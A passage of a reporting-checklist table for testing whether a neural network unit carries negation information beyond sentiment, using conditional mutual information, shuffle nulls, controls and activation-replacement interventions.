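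| Estimator and bins | Method, number of bins, and whether other choices change the result | Plug-in estimate; unit on or off; same conclusion with three activation bins |
| Null distribution | What the shuffle preserves, number of shuffles, and number of tests | 9,999 shuffles of negation within each sentiment; 200 units tested, so the threshold is p = 0.00025 |
| Effect size | Bias-corrected CMI and its ceiling, H(B\|A) | 0.12 of a possible 0.47 bits, p = 0.0001 |
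| Positive control | How often the test detects a known effect | Detects a simulated unit with a CMI of 0.012 bits about half the time |
| Negative control | The result when B should add nothing | About 0.003 bits for a simulated unit that follows the second annotator's labels |
| Use, if claimed | The intervention, its comparison, and the output measured | Replacing the activation between reviews matched on sentiment changes the predicted rating more than replacing those of random units |
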